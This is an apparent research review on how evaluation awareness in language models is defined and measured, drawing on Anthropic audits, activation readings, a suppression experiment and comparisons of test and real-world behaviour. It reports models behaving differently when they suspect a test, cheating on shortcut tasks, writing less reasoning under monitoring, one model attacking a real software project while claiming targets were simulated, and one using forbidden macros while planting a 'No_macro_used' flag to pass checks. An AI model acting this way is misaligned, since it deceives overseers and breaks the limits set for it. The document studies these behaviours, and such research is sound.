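Counts of such remarks can also rise for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more remarks about evaluation than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a change in how the model phrases refusals than to a large change in how it reasons about tests.

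Asking a model directly doesn't solve the problem, because a question such as "Does this look like a test?" is itself a hint, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. A model's answers may also conflict with its reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A definition based on what the model says would have to specify which of these statements counts.

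A model's silence about being tested is even harder to interpret. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports. Counting remarks about testing could therefore miss the models with the most to hide. Anthropic has sometimes inferred unspoken awareness from spoken awareness. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explained why it was withholding full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had clearly recognised the test in many runs of all three scenarios. The remaining runs were close variants, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the test in those too.

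### Readings from Claude Mythos Preview's activations

Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview using automated audits, which put the model through scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario or the model's instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then used the tool that turns activations into text, applying it to the colon after "Assistant", just before each of the model's turns. Models often store information there about their upcoming response.

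In 83.0% of turns, neither the model's words nor its activations showed any sign of test awareness. The signs were ambiguous in 9.4% and clear in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness* divides the clear cases into those where awareness appeared only in the activations (6.5% of all turns), only in the model's words (0.8%), and in both (0.3%).

In one example of unspoken awareness, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation as though the sale were real, but the tool's descriptions of the model's activations referred to a safety evaluation.

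The model openly mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the tool that reads its activations missed almost three quarters of these. A likely reason is that the researchers read the activations before the model started answering, so they couldn't detect a suspicion that formed while it was writing.

As a control, Anthropic applied the same tool to 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for programming. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness of being tested in the activations, and none showed it in the model's words. The low rate is reassuring, but programming sessions rarely involve dramatic subjects such as uranium or threats of shutdown. Dramatic content might cause false readings, and Anthropic acknowledges that these could be more common in real use with higher stakes. A fairer control would use real conversations as dramatic as the audits.

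The researchers also built a probe by comparing activations on prompts that said, for instance, "this is a test" with activations on prompts that described the same situation without saying so. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the other tool. It may have learned to detect announcements of a test rather than a model's own suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers had removed such announcements from the audits.

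### Suppressing the recognition

Neither reading shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does. To find out, Anthropic took an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview and weakened three directions in its activations. Each direction came from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test, whether people were monitoring outputs, or whether an agent behaved differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each direction at a tenth of the activations' typical size, about as strongly as they could without making the model's output strange. For comparison, they did the same with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

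The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any interference.

These results suggest that recognising tests made this model behave slightly better than it otherwise would have. But the three directions may have captured only part of that recognition, so the true effect could be larger. They may also have contained some general wariness, just as the "unsafe and risky code" feature combined an action with disapproval of it. The model would then have become more cooperative with misuse because it was less cautious, whether or not it still suspected a test.

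The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos as recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without leaving any trace in its reasoning. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos recognises tests is stronger than its evidence that Mythos adjusts its behaviour in response. Scenarios with especially high rates of unspoken awareness did not have obviously different alignment scores from other scenarios. The suppression experiment did find an effect, but it was modest and the experiment used an earlier version of the model.

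### Comparing tests with real use

A definition based on changes in behaviour doesn't require reading a model's activations, but a model can also behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models had lower success rates in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

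Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The agents' guesses about what the testers wanted seem to have mattered more than recognising a test, and none of the five definitions in the table mentions such guesses.

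A small experiment on Anthropic's models fits this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some runs opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Besides announcing a test, the line hints at what the test measures. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

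Under the role definition, Fable 5.2 was test-aware in this experiment and Fable 5.1 showed little sign of test awareness. The first definition wouldn't support either conclusion, because the model might not mention the line in its output.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

It would be easy to conclude that test awareness in Anthropic's models rose from 7.6% in April 2026 to 96% in December. The figures don't support that:

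| Figure | Model | What researchers counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | Claude Mythos Preview | Clear signs in words or activations | Turns in filtered audits |
| About 29% | Claude Mythos Preview | Signs in activations | Conversations in the audits |
| 0.3% | Claude Mythos Preview | Signs in activations | Turns in real programming sessions |
| 96% | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Considering whether it was in an evaluation | Runs of one AISI test |

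Changing only the unit of counting can change the measured rate of awareness a lot. If 7.6% of turns showed awareness, independently of each other, then 27% of four-turn conversations and 55% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. Anthropic also counted whole investigations, each of which can contain several conversations, and found signs of awareness in most investigations. Some of those investigations ended with a debriefing that included open discussion of evaluation.

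The figure also depends on the scenarios, so a developer can raise it by including more threats of shutdown or lower it by including more routine requests. The suppression experiment used slightly different scenarios from the main audits and a different version of the model, which can also affect the figure. Methods also change between models. For Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as significant, and introduced more detailed measurements. A trend would be convincing only if someone used the same method and scenarios for every model.

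### Poor measures and unsettled definitions

Several of the disagreements above come from poor measures, so better ones could resolve them. The tool missed remarks about tests that the model went on to write, and reading activations at more points might fix this. The rise in remarks that came from differently worded refusals is a counting problem. The probe and the text tool disagreed because at least one of them was inaccurate, and running both on conversations with carefully varied signs of a test would help show which.

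Anthropic has used definitions of test awareness that differ on whether a model counts as aware if it recognises a test and then does what it would have done anyway. Better instruments wouldn't settle this question. In April, Anthropic counted a model as having latent awareness when methods that examine its internals suggested that it thought it was in an evaluation. This comes close to defining the property by the measure, so a better tool would change what the definition covers. Anthropic has also used a stricter definition, which requires the recognition to affect a real choice. The first definition suits a developer who wants early warning, and the stricter one suits a developer who wants to know whether a test result is misleading.

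A definition also has to set how strongly a model must suspect a test to count as aware of it. A low threshold can be right for safety, because a model may behave well on the strength of a 20% chance that it is being tested. But if any passing thought of a test were enough, nearly every run in AISI's test would count.

Anthropic treats awareness of a grader as a separate case. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used macros anyway, and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The text tool's output described this as an attempt to get past automatic checks, although the model wrote nothing about grading. The model apparently expected something to check its work, but it need not have thought the situation was artificial, since a real client might check for macros too.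 Anthropic didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

The conflict between Mythos 5's reasoning and its answers may have both kinds of cause. A direct question changes the situation, so the answer may not reflect what the model assumed during the attack. Even with a perfect record of its activations, researchers could also disagree about whether a model believes a conclusion it reached through bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because a developer who accepted the excuse would be trusting the model to recognise simulations correctly.

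### Whether evidence from inside a model persuades anyone

Even an accurate reading of test awareness may not lead anyone to act. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals alone probably won't convince enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing the model. One example is a well-tested method that predicts an action will have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental, although nobody can understand how. Redwood Research doubts that this prediction, or suspicious readings from a deception probe, would be enough, because people would want to see the model do something they could recognise as bad.

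The argument allows several exceptions. Internal evidence can be persuasive if it also predicts how the model behaves. It can also lead researchers to an input that makes the model do something plainly harmful, though they must limit their search because enough searching might make any model look bad. Staff who trust a detector can take cheaper precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on certain detector readings.

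One reply is that few researchers plan to rely on internal evidence alone. If a probe for deceptive reasoning gives a high reading, they can treat it as a lead and investigate until they either find harmful behaviour, which would be the proof, or discover a false alarm. Dario Amodei was more hopeful about internal evidence in his 2025 essay on interpretability. He suggested that the debate about deception is so polarised partly because nobody can catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, which implies that seeing such thoughts would change minds.

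The reply works well for many properties but less well for test awareness. A model that behaves well because it recognises tests won't misbehave in one, so researchers have to remove the signs of the test, suppress the recognition or observe real use. If the model misbehaves after researchers alter its activations, a sceptic can blame the alteration. Rewriting the prompt gives more convincing evidence, because anyone can read both versions and compare the results. peralice's experiment had this advantage and needed no access to the model's internals.

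Redwood Research makes a prediction about people but offers no data on what persuades them. Existing decisions loosely fit the prediction. Anthropic withheld the Haiku results because of sentences the model had written, which anyone could read. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Both decisions sacrificed little compared with withdrawing a model that customers were paying for.

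### Recording a verdict so that others can check it

A developer who reports that a model is "not test-aware" should state which definition they are using. For deciding whether to trust a safety test, a reasonable definition is that a model is test-aware if it gives some weight to being in a test and would choose differently if it were sure it was in real use. The developer should also state the scope of the claim, such as the released version on programming tasks with internet access, because results from those tasks provide little evidence about how the model treats a suicidal user.

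Several measures are better than one, especially if they have different weaknesses, and their overlap can give a rough idea of how many cases all of them miss. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the Mythos Preview audits, the activations showed awareness in 6.8% of turns, the model's words showed it in 1.1%, and both did in 0.3%. If the two measures were independent and gave no false alarms, awareness would be present in about 6.8 × 1.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 25% of turns, more than three times the 7.6% that at least one of them detected. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so the 25% isn't a finding. But the weak overlap is a warning that both measures may miss many cases, so a low count from either is poor evidence that awareness is absent.

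The developer should also decide in advance what would count as a missed case. One possibility is a task where every measure gave a low reading, but the model's choice changes when researchers reword a clue that it is being tested, without changing the task. Researchers could then search for such tasks, preferably with help from outsiders who have no stake in the release.

Developers need to recheck old findings about test awareness when the methods change, as they would under any definition marked with its date. Anthropic hadn't applied its new method of reading activations to earlier models when it reported the 29%, so nobody could say whether Claude Mythos Preview suspected tests more often than they did. If developers keep the old weights and transcripts, they can run the new method on both. Given Hsu and Arnesen's result, researchers would also need to repeat any older experiment that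 cleared a model because telling it about an evaluation made no difference, this time including the test's objective.
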